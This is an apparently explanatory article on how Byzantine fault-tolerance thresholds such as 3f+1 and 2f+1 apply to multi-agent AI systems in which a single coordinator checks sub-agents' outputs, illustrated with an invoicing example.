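# Byzantine fault tolerance and the single central checker in multi-agent AI systems

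## The central-checker design and the kinds of fault it faces

Byzantine fault tolerance is the branch of distributed computing that deals with systems whose components may behave arbitrarily, for example by returning a wrong answer or sending different messages to different neighbours. Its main results are thresholds, the number of components a system needs to withstand a given number of faulty ones. Researchers derived them for groups of computers that vote or must agree with one another. In many AI systems, by contrast, one agent, usually a large language model with software tools, splits a job, hands the parts to specialised sub-agents and decides alone whether to accept what they return. Which of the thresholds still hold for such a system, and what replaces those that do not?

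The fault thresholds apply to voting and agreement, and a system with one checker doesn't vote. If the checker never erred, every sub-agent could be faulty and still no wrong output would get through, although the job would stall until something could do each part properly. Real checkers do err, so the relevant measures are the share of wrong outputs the checker accepts and the share of right outputs it rejects, rather than the number of faulty sub-agents. A single faulty checker can let a wrong result out. Protecting against that requires multiple checkers, and the thresholds then apply to them, but only to the extent that they fail independently. A single checker also limits how much work the system can get through.

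### How the design works

*Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), traces the practice of splitting a job among agents to conflicts that arise when a single agent has to hold every skill. Its instructions, limited working context and objectives begin to interfere with one another. Specialised agents avoid this, but something has to coordinate them.

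Suppose a small consultancy wants to bill a client for its work in March, and the user types a one-sentence request. The coordinator has four sub-agents, one each for mail, calendar, spreadsheet and browser. They are app-specialised, meaning that nothing else in the system has the tools or access to do their work.

The coordinator first breaks the job into parts and works out which part depends on which. The calendar agent lists the hours worked for the client, and the browser agent fetches a purchase-order number from the client's supplier website. These two tasks can run at the same time. The spreadsheet agent needs the hours before it can build the invoice, which comes to £14,800 for 37 hours at £400 an hour. Finally, the mail agent writes a covering letter to the client's accounts department.

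The coordinator reads each part as it comes back. If the part looks right, the coordinator accepts it and passes it to whichever agent needs it next. If not, it sends the part back for another attempt, perhaps with a note on what is wrong, or changes the plan. Once it has accepted every part, it combines them and releases the mail. Some systems leave the judging to a separate evaluator agent. The checker is whichever component accepts or rejects the outputs, and the design is central as long as there is only one checker.

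The mail agent needs particular care because it acts outside the system by emailing the client. The checker has to see each draft before the agent sends it, since rejecting an email the client has already opened achieves nothing.

Microsoft's UFO2 (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which automates work on Windows desktops, comes close to this description. Its central HostAgent turns a request into a graph of subtasks ordered by dependency, opens the application that each subtask needs and starts an AppAgent to run it. The AppAgent repeatedly reads the application's state from screenshots and from the data that Windows provides for accessibility software, picks an action (a click or a direct call to the program) and carries it out, until it reaches one of two end states, FINISH or FAIL. Intermediate results go onto a "blackboard", a record that all the agents can read and add to. In *UFO3*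 (2025), a successor that uses UFO2 as its Windows component, the HostAgent regains control after either FINISH or FAIL and chooses whether to retry, re-plan or go on to the next subtask.

It is less clear how much checking happens at that point. A system can have a central design and still do rather little checking at the centre. In UFO2, FINISH is the AppAgent's report on its own work. A language-model judge also grades a session as success, partial success or failure, but it works from the session's log, and Zhang and colleagues describe its grades as material for dashboards, debugging and failure analysis, not as a check that work must pass. The safeguard against dangerous actions is in the AppAgent rather than at the centre. An AppAgent that recognises an action as risky enters a PENDING state and asks the user to confirm, but it does not pause if it fails to recognise the risk.

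*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same layout in Microsoft's general-purpose Magentic-One, where a central orchestrator keeps its plans and intermediate results in a ledger. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) treats the "centralised orchestrator with specialised delegates" as one of four standard arrangements, and notes that the delegates generally cannot see the whole task. If the client had negotiated a lower rate by email last week, the spreadsheet agent could not know that £400 was out of date, and only the coordinator would be in a position to notice.

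### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, calls a component faulty once its behaviour no longer fits its specification. This definition assumes that the component has a specification, but the spreadsheet agent has only a sentence or two of English from the coordinator, which is much less detailed than a processor's manual.

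In a crash fault, the mild case, the component stops and sends nothing more. If the calendar program freezes, the calendar agent freezes with it and the list of hours never arrives. This cannot mislead the coordinator about the hours, but the coordinator can only detect the missing message by waiting for a set time and then giving up. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) point out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that such a time-out presupposes a known maximum for how long a message takes to produce and deliver. Agents that browse websites and reason at variable length have no natural maximum. The coordinator cannot distinguish a browser agent waiting on a slow supplier website from one that has crashed, so if its time-out is short, it will sometimes restart an agent that was about to answer. UFO2's FAIL state is easier to handle because the agent itself reports that the application has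 crashed or that it lacks a permission.

A Byzantine fault is any departure from the specification. For example, the spreadsheet agent might return a tidy invoice for £18,400 with two digits swapped. It might also equivocate, sending conflicting messages to different recipients. In that case, the coordinator might receive £14,800 while the blackboard, from which the mail agent copies the figure into the covering letter, shows £18,400.

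The name "Byzantine" comes from Lamport and colleagues' story about equivocation, in which generals surrounding a city must agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them may send "attack" to one colleague and "retreat" to another. The field's best-known threshold, 3f + 1 components to withstand f faulty ones, applies to this problem when messages carry no unforgeable signature. Usage has since divided. Schneider counts all arbitrary behaviour as Byzantine, including collusion. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) reserves the word for failures that look different to different users, and would class the plain wrong total as a "content failure". The broad sense is more useful for AI agents, because a central checker is there to catch plausible wrong answers.

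### Wrong without malice

A Byzantine fault does not require intent, despite the talk of traitors, so a language model that confidently gives a wrong total can be Byzantine without meaning to deceive. Lamport and colleagues distinguished random malfunction from "malicious intelligence" as sources of trouble, and *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) named software errors alongside attacks as causes of arbitrary behaviour. For language models, He and colleagues likewise note that a model may invent a tool call or misread an instruction even when there is no attacker.

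Reid and colleagues give an invented example in which an otherwise excellent forecasting agent misreads a bar chart, taking 10.5K units for 105K. The procurement agent trusts the forecast and places rush orders for 105,000. Although nobody has attacked the system, the procurement agent receives the same message a saboteur would have sent, just as fluent and with no sign of doubt. A checker in its place would have only the output to go on, so it could not treat honest mistakes differently from sabotage.

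The failures in UFO2's own tests were of this non-malicious kind. Zhang and colleagues manually reviewed every failure of a basic version of the system running on GPT-4o. On a benchmark of 154 Windows tasks, more than 62% of the failures happened because the agent couldn't find a button or field it needed, and the rest were caused by poor plans or mistakes in carrying them out. Models have improved so much since April 2025 that these proportions are out of date.

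The milder crash model assumes, as Lamport and colleagues put it, that a computer may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly. Language models can respond incorrectly, so the crash model does not apply to them.

Still, the Byzantine label may overstate the problem, because it describes a worst case. Castro and Liskov allow for an adversary that coordinates the faulty machines and delays messages to do the most damage, whereas slips in arithmetic are not timed or coordinated to cause harm. A design that withstands the adversary also withstands slips, but it includes protection that it may not need, and Avižienis and colleagues warn that the added redundancy and complexity can make a system less dependable overall. Testers can also measure how often slips occur, which they can't do for a clever adversary's attacks, so slips can be analyzed with probabilities as well as worst-case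 counts.

### What it means to survive a fault

Suppose the checker adds up the lines of an invoice and gets £14,800, but the stated total is £18,400. If the checker only holds the invoice back, it has detected the fault. If the client still receives a correct invoice, the system has masked the fault. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in a textbook chapter on fault tolerance, illustrate the difference with an example from computer networks. A link that discards a damaged frame detects an error, and a protocol that times out and resends the lost data masks the loss.

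If a checker can detect a wrong answer but not correct it, the system returns no answer instead of a wrong one. A "fail-stop" processor works on the same principle, halting before any other processor can see an erroneous result. Schneider set out to approximate such a processor in *Byzantine Generals in Action*.

A system can mask a fault in two ways. Three replicas of the spreadsheet agent could each work out the total, and the system could use the figure that two of them agree on. Or the checker could reject the first attempt and accept a better second one. Avižienis and colleagues reserve "masking" for redundancy that runs all the time, as the three replicas do, and call the other method "detection and recovery". The consultancy has only one spreadsheet agent, so it depends on recovery, and a second attempt helps only if it is better than the first.

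Safety and liveness describe what the user wants from all this. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the pair a precise form. A safety property rules out some "bad thing", and if the bad thing does happen, there is an identifiable point in the run after which no continuation can put matters right. For the invoice, that point is the moment at which a wrong total goes out to the client. A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens, and here no finite stretch of the run is beyond rescue: however many attempts the checker has rejected, the next may be the right invoice. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of a program's runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The consultancy's wish divides accordingly into "no wrong invoice goes out" and "a right invoice eventually does". (Avižienis and colleagues use "safety"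 differently, for the absence of catastrophic consequences.)

A checker can easily be safe by rejecting everything, but then no invoice ever goes out. If it accepts everything, every invoice goes out, including the wrong ones.

"Eventually" is also a lenient requirement for an invoice. Adding a deadline changes the requirement from a liveness property to a safety property under Alpern and Schneider's definition, because "a right invoice by 30 April" fails at an identifiable moment and nothing afterwards can repair the failure. The deadline also limits the number of retries, and each right output that the checker rejects by mistake uses one up.

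### Faulty sub-agents and a faulty checker

In the examples so far, the spreadsheet agent has made errors and the checker has worked correctly. Tolerating a faulty checker is harder than tolerating faulty sub-agents, because nothing else in the design catches the errors the checker misses.

Avižienis and colleagues note that any mechanism for detecting failures can itself fail in two ways, by raising a false alarm or by failing to signal a real failure. In the invoice example, a false alarm means the checker rejects the correct £14,800, which takes extra time and therefore reduces liveness. A missed failure means it accepts £18,400, which breaks safety at once. The checker's false-reject rate, a, and false-accept rate, b, measure how often each error happens.

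A coordinator that is also the checker can introduce errors through its instructions, before there is any output to check. Suppose it asks for all the hours in March, although the contract covers only the first twenty. The calendar agent lists 37 and the spreadsheet agent multiplies correctly, but the invoice is wrong even though both agents followed their instructions. He et al. describe this pattern, in which an orchestrator's faulty planning spreads through the system while the individual agents meet their specifications. None of the sub-agents is faulty by Schneider's definition. If the coordinator misread the contract, it will probably apply the same misreading when it checks the invoice.

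Schneider observes that a computer service running on a single server can be only as fault tolerant as the processor it runs on, and the same applies to a single central checker. Avižienis and colleagues conclude more generally that the mechanisms that provide fault tolerance also need protection from faults, and they mention replicated voters and "self-checking checkers" as ways to provide it.

The number of faulty sub-agents the system can tolerate depends on whether the checker is sound. If it is, and nothing leaves the system without its release, then even if all four sub-agents are faulty, the worst they can do is leave the client without an invoice. If the checker is faulty, one faulty sub-agent is enough to send out a wrong invoice. If the faulty checker also writes the sub-agents' instructions, a wrong invoice can go out even when no sub-agent is faulty.

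## Where the replication thresholds come from

The standard way to tolerate a faulty component is to run several copies of it and compare their outputs. The number of copies needed depends on what does the comparison and on what the copies must agree on.

Schneider gives two thresholds for the easiest case, in which something reliable collects every output. If faulty replicas only stop, and the rest of the system can tell that they have stopped, f + 1 replicas are enough to tolerate f failures, because at least one replica remains and its output is correct. If faulty replicas can return anything, the system needs 2f + 1 replicas and takes the majority answer. With three copies of the consultancy's spreadsheet agent, two correct copies can therefore outvote one that returns £18,400.

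This works only if the non-faulty copies start from the same figures. Suppose a faulty calendar agent reports 37 hours to the first copy, 40 to the second and 35 to the third. Each copy correctly multiplies its figure by £400, giving totals of £14,800, £16,000 and £14,000. No two totals match, although none of the three copies is faulty. Lamport and colleagues point out that any single input comes from a single component, such as a clock or a radar, and that connecting every processor to the same wire does not help, because a faulty unit can put a marginal signal on the wire that some processors read as 0 and others as 1. The copies therefore have to exchange the values they received, and a faulty copy can send false values in that exchange too.

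*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) grew out of SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for controlling aircraft that the research institute SRI was developing. Its processors had to agree on the time, sensor readings and the results of diagnostic tests, and the designers at first assumed that simple majority votes would be enough. According to Lamport's later note on the paper, people generally believed at the time that a three-processor system could tolerate one faulty processor.

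### Three generals and one traitor

To show why three are too few, Lamport and colleagues reduced the problem to one sender. A commanding general sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants, and the method they follow must satisfy two conditions, known as interactive consistency:

- IC1: all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- IC2: if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

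The commander stands for the unit that supplies an input, and the lieutenants stand for the processors that use it. Messages are "oral", meaning the sender completely controls their content, so a traitor can change an order when passing it on.

With one commander, two lieutenants and at most one traitor, three cases are enough to produce a contradiction.

| Case | Traitor | Commander to Lieutenant 1 | Commander to Lieutenant 2 | Lieutenant 2 reports to Lieutenant 1 | Lieutenant 1 reports to Lieutenant 2 |
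|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lieutenant 2 | attack | attack | "he said retreat" | "he said attack" |
| B | Commander | attack | retreat | "he said retreat" | "he said attack" |
| C | Lieutenant 1 | retreat | retreat | "he said retreat" | "he said attack" |

In case A the commander is loyal, so IC2 obliges Lieutenant 1 to attack. In case B Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages, cannot tell the cases apart, and so attacks again. In case C the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 must retreat. Lieutenant 2 receives the same two messages in case B as in case C, and so retreats in case B. The two loyal lieutenants therefore act differently in case B, which violates IC1.

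Further rounds of messages don't help, because a traitor can repeat the same lies in every round. But Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of this informal argument, since they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. Pease and colleagues give the rigorous proof in the 1980 paper. For any n up to 3f, they split the processors into three groups of at most f members and construct three complete histories of who told what to whom. In one, the third group is faulty. The first group cannot distinguish this history from one in which the third group is sound and holds one value, and the second group cannot distinguish it from one in which the third group is sound and holds a different value. The first two groups therefore record different values for the third, however many rounds they exchange.

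Lamport and colleagues found a shorter way to extend the impossibility result for three generals to larger groups. Suppose a method let six generals survive two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each simulating two of the six. One traitor among the three would corrupt only two of the six, which the method can handle, so three generals could survive one traitor. They can't, so no such method for six exists. The same reasoning rules out every n below 3f + 1, apart from the trivial case of two generals.

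Lamport and colleagues show that approximate agreement requires no fewer participants than exact agreement, which matters for AI agents because they seldom return identical text. Suppose three generals, one of them a traitor, could guarantee that the loyal ones choose attack times within ten minutes of one another and of a loyal commander's order. The commander could then send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who arrives at a time of 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who arrives at 1:50 or later retreats. One who lands in between copies the other lieutenant's decision, or retreats if the other is also undecided. Two loyal lieutenants' times are never more than ten minutes apart, so one cannot decide to attack while the other decides to retreat. The three generals would therefore have reached exact agreement, which is impossible with a traitor among them.

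### Why four are enough

With four generals, the method takes two rounds. The commander sends an order to the three lieutenants, and each lieutenant relays it to the other two. Every lieutenant then has three reports of the order and follows the majority, or retreats if there is no majority.

If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one, so the majority is right. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and accurately relay the orders they received. They then have the same three reports, even if those reports conflict, and by applying the same rule they reach the same result.

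The faulty calendar agent and the three copies of the spreadsheet agent make four parties with one fault. After the copies exchange what they heard, each holds the figures 37, 40 and 35. No figure has a majority, but Lamport and colleagues also allow the median, which would lead all three copies to use 37 hours and return £14,800. The median matches the true figure here only by luck, since if the calendar agent had sent 38, 40 and 35, the copies would have agreed on a wrong invoice.

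The method extends to any f, provided that n is at least 3f + 1, but the number of messages grows quickly. The method takes f + 1 rounds, and each additional round multiplies the messages because every report has to be relayed again. Four generals with one traitor need nine messages, while seven generals with two traitors need 156.

### The same number from overlapping quorums

The generals' method relies on detecting missing messages, which requires a known maximum delivery delay. On a network without one, the group has to act without hearing from everyone. Castro and Liskov designed their protocol for such networks. Each decision in their protocol needs a quorum, a fixed number q of matching votes, and the threshold 3f + 1 follows from two requirements on q.

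The first is for liveness. As many as f replicas may never answer, so the remaining ones must be able to form a quorum alone:

q ≤ n − f

The other is for safety. Two quorums must never form for conflicting decisions. Any two groups of q replicas drawn from n have at least 2q − n members in common. A faulty member may vote both ways, whereas a correct member votes only once, so the decisions are safe if every overlap contains a correct member. That requires an overlap larger than f:

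2q − n > f

Substituting the largest permitted quorum, q = n − f, into the second condition gives 2(n − f) − n > f. This simplifies to n > 3f, which is the same as n ≥ 3f + 1 because n is a whole number.

| f | n | Smallest q that is safe | Largest q that is live | Does any q work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | no |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | yes, 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | yes, 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 | yes, 4 or 5 |
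| 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | no |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 | yes, 5 |

In a system with four replicas, one of them faulty, and a quorum of three, any two quorums share at least two replicas. Since only one replica is faulty, at least one of those shared replicas is correct. If the faulty replica stops responding, the other three can still form a quorum.

With three replicas, A, B and C, the designer has to give up one requirement or the other. Suppose the quorum is two and B is faulty. B votes with A for an invoice of £14,800 and with C for one of £18,400. Both invoices then have a quorum, and the only replica in both quorums is B. Raising the quorum to three prevents this, but then B can block every decision by not voting.

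The table also shows that a system with five or six replicas still cannot survive a second fault. Castro and Liskov observe that replicas beyond 3f + 1 only slow the system down, because they add messages without adding fault tolerance.

Castro and Liskov justify the number slightly differently. A replica must be able to proceed after n − f replies. The f replicas that have not replied may just be slow, in which case f of those that did reply may be faulty. For the correct replies to outnumber the faulty ones, n − 2f must exceed f. Pease and colleagues had already used the overlap argument in 1980 to show that two processors cannot record different values, since any two sets of more than (n + f)/2 processors have more than f in common.

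Quorum overlap prevents two conflicting decisions, but the replicas may still fail to reach any decision. If four replicas split two against two, neither side has the required quorum of three, and the split is permanent if replicas can't change their votes. Lecture slides from Stanford call these "stuck states" and show that they arise even when the only possible faults are crashes. Castro and Liskov reduce the risk by having one replica, the primary, propose the order of requests and the others vote on it. If the primary stalls or sends conflicting proposals, the others' timers run out and the next replica in line takes over. Because the role rotates, at most f primaries in a row can be faulty.

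The client needs fewer votes than the replicas do. It accepts a result once f + 1 replicas have sent the same one, because at least one of them must be correct and the correct replicas have already agreed with each other. Even with this voting, a replicated file system that Castro and Liskov built on their protocol ran only 3% slower than the unreplicated version on a standard benchmark.

### What changes the number

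The 3f + 1 threshold comes from requiring f + 1 members in the overlap. If a system needs k members in the overlap instead, the same algebra gives n ≥ 2f + k. Several other thresholds in the literature follow from how large k has to be.

If replicas can crash but never send false messages, one shared member is enough, because it will report its vote correctly. Then k = 1 and n = 2f + 1, so three replicas can tolerate one crash.

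With trusted hardware, 2f + 1 replicas are also enough to tolerate f Byzantine faults. Each replica has a tamper-proof counter that stamps every message with a number it never reuses. A faulty replica can still send incorrect messages, but it cannot send two different messages under the same number without being detected. Even a faulty replica in the overlap between two quorums therefore cannot vote both ways. Protocols such as MinBFT use this method, which requires that the counter itself never fail.

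Other systems need more than 3f + 1 servers. In *Byzantine Quorum Systems* (1997), Malkhi and Reiter considered servers that store data without running an agreement protocol among themselves. A client writes a value to one quorum, and a client later reads from another. If the data carry a signature that servers cannot forge, one correct server in the overlap can prove the latest value, and n > 3f is enough. Without signatures, up to f faulty servers can return fabricated values, so the reader can trust a value only if f + 1 servers report it. The overlap must then contain f + 1 correct servers in addition to the f faulty ones, which gives k = 2f + 1 and n = 4f + 1, or five servers to tolerate one fault.

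Signatures help the generals even more. If every order carries the commander's unforgeable signature, Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent a "retreat". If the commander signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants discover this when they exchange what they received, and they reach the same decision by applying the same rule to the same pair of orders. Lamport and colleagues prove that with signatures the problem is solvable for any number of traitors.

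However, this result depends on timing, since a lieutenant has to know when no more messages will come. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) studied "partially synchronous" systems, where either a maximum delay exists but nobody knows it, or a known maximum holds only from some unknown moment on. The next table gives the smallest group that can reach consensus despite f faults under each assumption about delays.

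| Faults | Known maximum delay | Partially synchronous | No maximum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes only | any number | 2f + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, signed messages | any number | 3f + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | impossible |

"Any number" means that no proportion of faulty members defeats the protocol, and "impossible" means that no deterministic protocol survives even one crash.

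Signatures make no difference in the middle column. Dwork and colleagues prove this by dividing 3f processors into three groups of f, called P, Q and R. P starts with the value 0, R starts with 1, and Q is faulty. Q behaves towards P as though everyone's value were 0, and towards R as though everyone's value were 1, while the network delays all messages between P and R. To P, R seems to have crashed, and P must be able to decide without R, so it decides 0. R decides 1 for the same reason. Q signed both sets of messages with its own signature, but P and R can't compare them to expose Q while their messages to each other are delayed.

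Decentralized Thoughts' *On the impossibility of Byzantine agreement for n equals 3f* (2019) explains that when delays are known, even one correct member can warn all the others in time, so protocols typically wait for only f + 1 of 2f + 1 members. When delays are uncertain, two minorities could settle on different values before hearing from each other. Protocols therefore wait for 2f + 1 of 3f + 1 members, which always include a majority of the correct ones.

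Real networks may fall between the synchronous and partially synchronous cases. *Granular Synchrony* (2024) examines systems in which some links are synchronous, meaning they have a known maximum delay, and others are only partially synchronous. Byzantine consensus is possible in these systems if and only if every group of n − 2f correct members can reach at least f + 1 correct members, counting themselves, over synchronous links. Without synchronous links, each group can reach only its own members, so n − 2f must be at least f + 1, which again gives a minimum of 3f + 1 members. Each synchronous link can lower this requirement somewhat.

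Declaring a maximum delay just to claim the lower numbers is risky. Castro and Liskov criticize earlier systems for this, because an attacker could slow down correct machines until the others took them for faulty and expelled them. Their own protocol never relies on timing for safety, but for liveness it must assume that delays do not outgrow its lengthening time-outs forever. A group of AI agents whose answers take anywhere from seconds to hours belongs in the middle column at best, so signing their messages would not lower its threshold below 3f + 1.

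### What every threshold assumes

All these numbers apply only if the replicas do the same deterministic task. Schneider requires that a replica's outputs depend only on the sequence of requests it has processed, not on the time or on anything else going on in the system. Correct replicas that start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order then return the same outputs. A program that keeps reading a changing sensor does not meet this requirement, because its output depends on how fast it runs. Neither does a browser agent that looks up a price on a live website, or a language model that samples its words at random.

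Castro and Liskov faced a mild form of this problem in their file system, which records when each file last changed. If each replica used its own clock, their records would diverge, so the primary proposes a time and the group agrees on it along with the request. The replicas must still be able to judge, by a fixed rule, whether the proposed value is acceptable. This is easy for a timestamp, but judging a covering letter would require something very like the checker.

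A vote counts matches, so it also requires correct outputs to be comparable. To save bandwidth, Castro and Liskov have one replica send the full result while the others send only a digest, a short code computed from the result that changes if a single character does. Two correct copies of an invoice total would match under this scheme, but two equally good covering letters would not if one opened with "Please find attached" and the other with "I attach". Three good letters could therefore fail to produce a majority. The designer can have the replicas vote on something narrower, such as the amount due, but that vote does not check the rest of the letter.

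The oral version of the results by Lamport and colleagues also assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent each one, and that the absence of a message is detectable. A blackboard shared by several agents meets the second condition only if the system reliably records who wrote each entry. With exactly 3f + 1 generals, their oral method also needs a direct link between every pair. They mention that an algorithm by Danny Dolev needs fewer links, but no method can guarantee agreement if two loyal lieutenants can communicate only through traitors. In a central design where sub-agents exchange messages only through the coordinator, four copies of the spreadsheet agent could not protect themselves against a faulty coordinator, even though four is the number required to tolerate one fault.

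The theorems hold if at most f members are faulty, and they guarantee nothing if more than f are. They do not require the faults to be statistically independent. Schneider allows the faulty members to collude, as do Castro and Liskov, so the theorems cover two conspiring traitors among seven generals as well as one traitor among four.

Independence matters earlier, when designers choose f. Schneider notes that they typically base the choice on statistics about component reliability. Suppose each of four replicas has a 5% chance of being faulty on a given job. If the faults are independent, the chance that two or more replicas are faulty at once, exceeding f = 1, is about 1.4%. If all four always fail together, the chance is 5%, the same as for a single replica. The theorem holds in both cases, but in the second, f = 1 is a poor description of the system. This is why Castro and Liskov, whose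 proof allows faulty replicas to collude, still assume independent failures in practice and recommend that replicas run different code and different operating systems under different administrators.

When the designer knows which replicas are likely to fail together, expressing fault tolerance as a single number, f, can require more replicas than necessary. Malkhi and Reiter replace f with a list of the sets of servers that might be faulty at the same time. For signed data, a workable quorum system exists if and only if no three sets on the list together include every server. For example, three of seven servers may fail together because they share the same software, while the other four fail only one at a time. The group of three and any two of the other servers make five, which leaves two uncovered, so seven servers suffice. A designer who knew only that up to three servers might fail would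 need ten. Extending the thresholds to replicas that make the same honest mistakes requires further assumptions about how often they do so.

Finally, the Byzantine protocols are designed to produce agreement among parties who do not trust one another. Each loyal general has to act and has no referee to ask, so the protocol must bring them all to the same decision, whether or not it is correct. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their solution only guarantees that every processor uses the same value. If the coordinator tells four sound replicas to bill 37 hours when the contract covers 20, they will all agree on £14,800. Pease and colleagues point out that the method does not have to identify the traitor either. Where a single component makes the decision, it has no other decision-makers to agree with, which changes the number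 of replicas it needs.

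## Which thresholds apply when one checker decides

The 3f + 1 threshold keeps correct components from reaching different decisions, so every proof of it involves at least two correct components. In the generals' story, the failure is that one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats. This can't happen in a system with one checker, because only the checker decides. If a faulty copy of the spreadsheet agent votes for both £14,800 and £18,400, the checker receives both votes and can detect the contradiction and ignore that copy.

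This changes the quorum arithmetic. With several deciders, a quorum of q votes has to satisfy 2q − n > f, because otherwise conflicting quorums could form in different places. A checker that counts each copy once and decides once doesn't need this condition. Two simpler ones remain:

q ≥ f + 1

q ≤ n − f

Suppose a central checker accepts an answer when q of n copies vote for it, and up to f copies may be faulty. If q is at least f + 1, any q matching votes include one from a correct copy, so the answer is right. If q is at most n − f, the correct copies can form a quorum without the faulty ones. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 2f + 1. Tolerating two faults therefore takes five copies, compared with seven if the copies had to agree among themselves without a central checker.

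The checker doesn't need a time-out. It accepts an answer as soon as f + 1 copies have returned it, and enough correct copies will eventually do so, however slow the supplier's website is. But a group of deciders needs some limit on delays.

A trustworthy coordinator can also prevent a faulty calendar agent from reporting different hours to each copy of the spreadsheet agent. If the calendar agent reports only to the coordinator, which passes one figure to every copy, the totals match. They may all be wrong, but the copies no longer need to exchange messages to compare what they received.

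### Comparing outputs

A checker that can only compare outputs cannot manage with fewer than 2f + 1 copies. Suppose the consultancy had two copies of the calendar agent, at most one of them faulty, and a checker with no access to the calendar itself. It could face either of these situations:

| Hours in the calendar | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | correct, returns 37 | faulty, returns 46 |
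| 46 | faulty, returns 37 | correct, returns 46 |

In both situations, the checker receives "37" from the first copy and "46" from the second. Any fixed rule gives the same answer both times, so it is wrong in one of them. A checker that tosses a coin is still wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations. The same argument applies for larger f, because any number of copies up to 2f can be split into two groups of at most f, with each group taking the place of one copy.

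*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proves the same bound for machine learning spread over many computers, where a central server adds up results from workers. The proof constructs two different sets of true results, each with its own pattern of faults, that leave the server with identical messages. It covers any way of encoding the results, so no encoding can reduce the number of copies below 2f + 1. In one test with 45 workers, five of them faulty, each piece of work needed 11 copies, and the computing time per round rose from 1.6 seconds to about 21.

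Detecting a fault takes fewer copies than masking one. If f + 1 copies all return the same answer, at least one of them is correct, so the answer is right. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, but the checker can't tell which. For this reason, an old sailors' rule advises taking one chronometer to sea or three, but never two. The rule is too strict for an invoice, where knowing that one of two totals is wrong is enough to stop the invoice from going out.

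*Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019) turns this difference into a procedure. A master gives each piece of work to f + 1 workers and compares the results. It assigns the work to f more workers only if the results disagree, then takes the majority of the 2f + 1 answers and excludes the workers that were wrong. *ZZ and the Art of Practical BFT Execution* (Wood, Singh and colleagues, 2011) applies a similar idea to replicated services, normally running f + 1 copies and starting others only after a failure.

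Excluding faulty workers suits AI agents less well. Gupta and Vaidya assume that the same workers remain faulty throughout, whereas a language model that makes a mistake on one job in twenty may do the other nineteen correctly. A system that expelled every copy of the model after its first mistake would eventually run out of copies.

Gupta and Vaidya also save work by checking only some rounds, chosen at random. With one possible faulty worker and checks in a tenth of the rounds, at least 93% of the computation is useful on average. A worker that tampers with half its results has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection for 100 rounds. Training can recover from the bad updates that get through before a check catches the worker, but the consultancy can't take back an invoice the client has already read.

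The distinction between 3f + 1 and 2f + 1 was already familiar from replicated servers. In the design by Castro and Liskov, the same 3f + 1 machines agree on the order of requests and carry them out. *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) divides these jobs between two groups. The first has 3f + 1 machines, and at least 2f + 1 of them must certify each request's place in the sequence. The second group carries out the requests in that order. Every machine in the second group can verify the certificates, so the group doesn't have to agree on the order itself, and 2g + 1 machines are enough to tolerate g faults. The client accepts a reply once g + 1 machines have returned it.

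This design needs four ordering machines and three executing machines to survive one fault in each group. It saves on the executing machines, which are the more expensive group. The ordering software is generic, but every application needs its own execution code, and a designer who wants copies that fail in different ways has to pay for several versions of that code.

In the consultancy's system, the sub-agents handle execution and the coordinator handles ordering. This single coordinator replaces the whole group of 3f + 1, which is acceptable only if the coordinator is trustworthy. Yin and colleagues recognized this problem. Earlier designs put the vote-counting component inside the client, where it fails only when the client does. If the designer moves it elsewhere, it becomes a single point of failure, and replicating it raises the question "Who votes on the voters?"

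### Outputs that vary without being wrong

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that classical Byzantine guarantees do not apply to networks of language-model agents, because the agents' outputs vary at random and their opaque reasoning makes their behaviour hard to verify. The variation makes covering letters very hard to compare, but it is much less of a problem for invoice totals.

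A designer can also remove some of the variation at its source. The ordering machines of Yin and colleagues attach an agreed timestamp, like the one in Castro and Liskov's file system, and a set of random bits to each request, so that all the executing machines use the same values. A coordinator could similarly give every copy of an agent the same date and exchange rate, but that would not make copies running on different language models write the same letter.

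Distributed machine learning has always faced this problem. A central "parameter server" sends a model's current parameters to a group of workers. Each worker uses its own sample of data to compute a gradient, a list of numbers indicating how to change the parameters to reduce the model's error. The server combines the gradients, updates the parameters and begins the next round. Because the samples differ, two correct workers almost never return the same gradient.

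Servers usually average the gradients that workers send. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove that a single faulty worker can then force any result by choosing which value to send. They propose a rule called Krum for n workers, of which up to f may be faulty. For each gradient, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then selects the gradient with the lowest sum.

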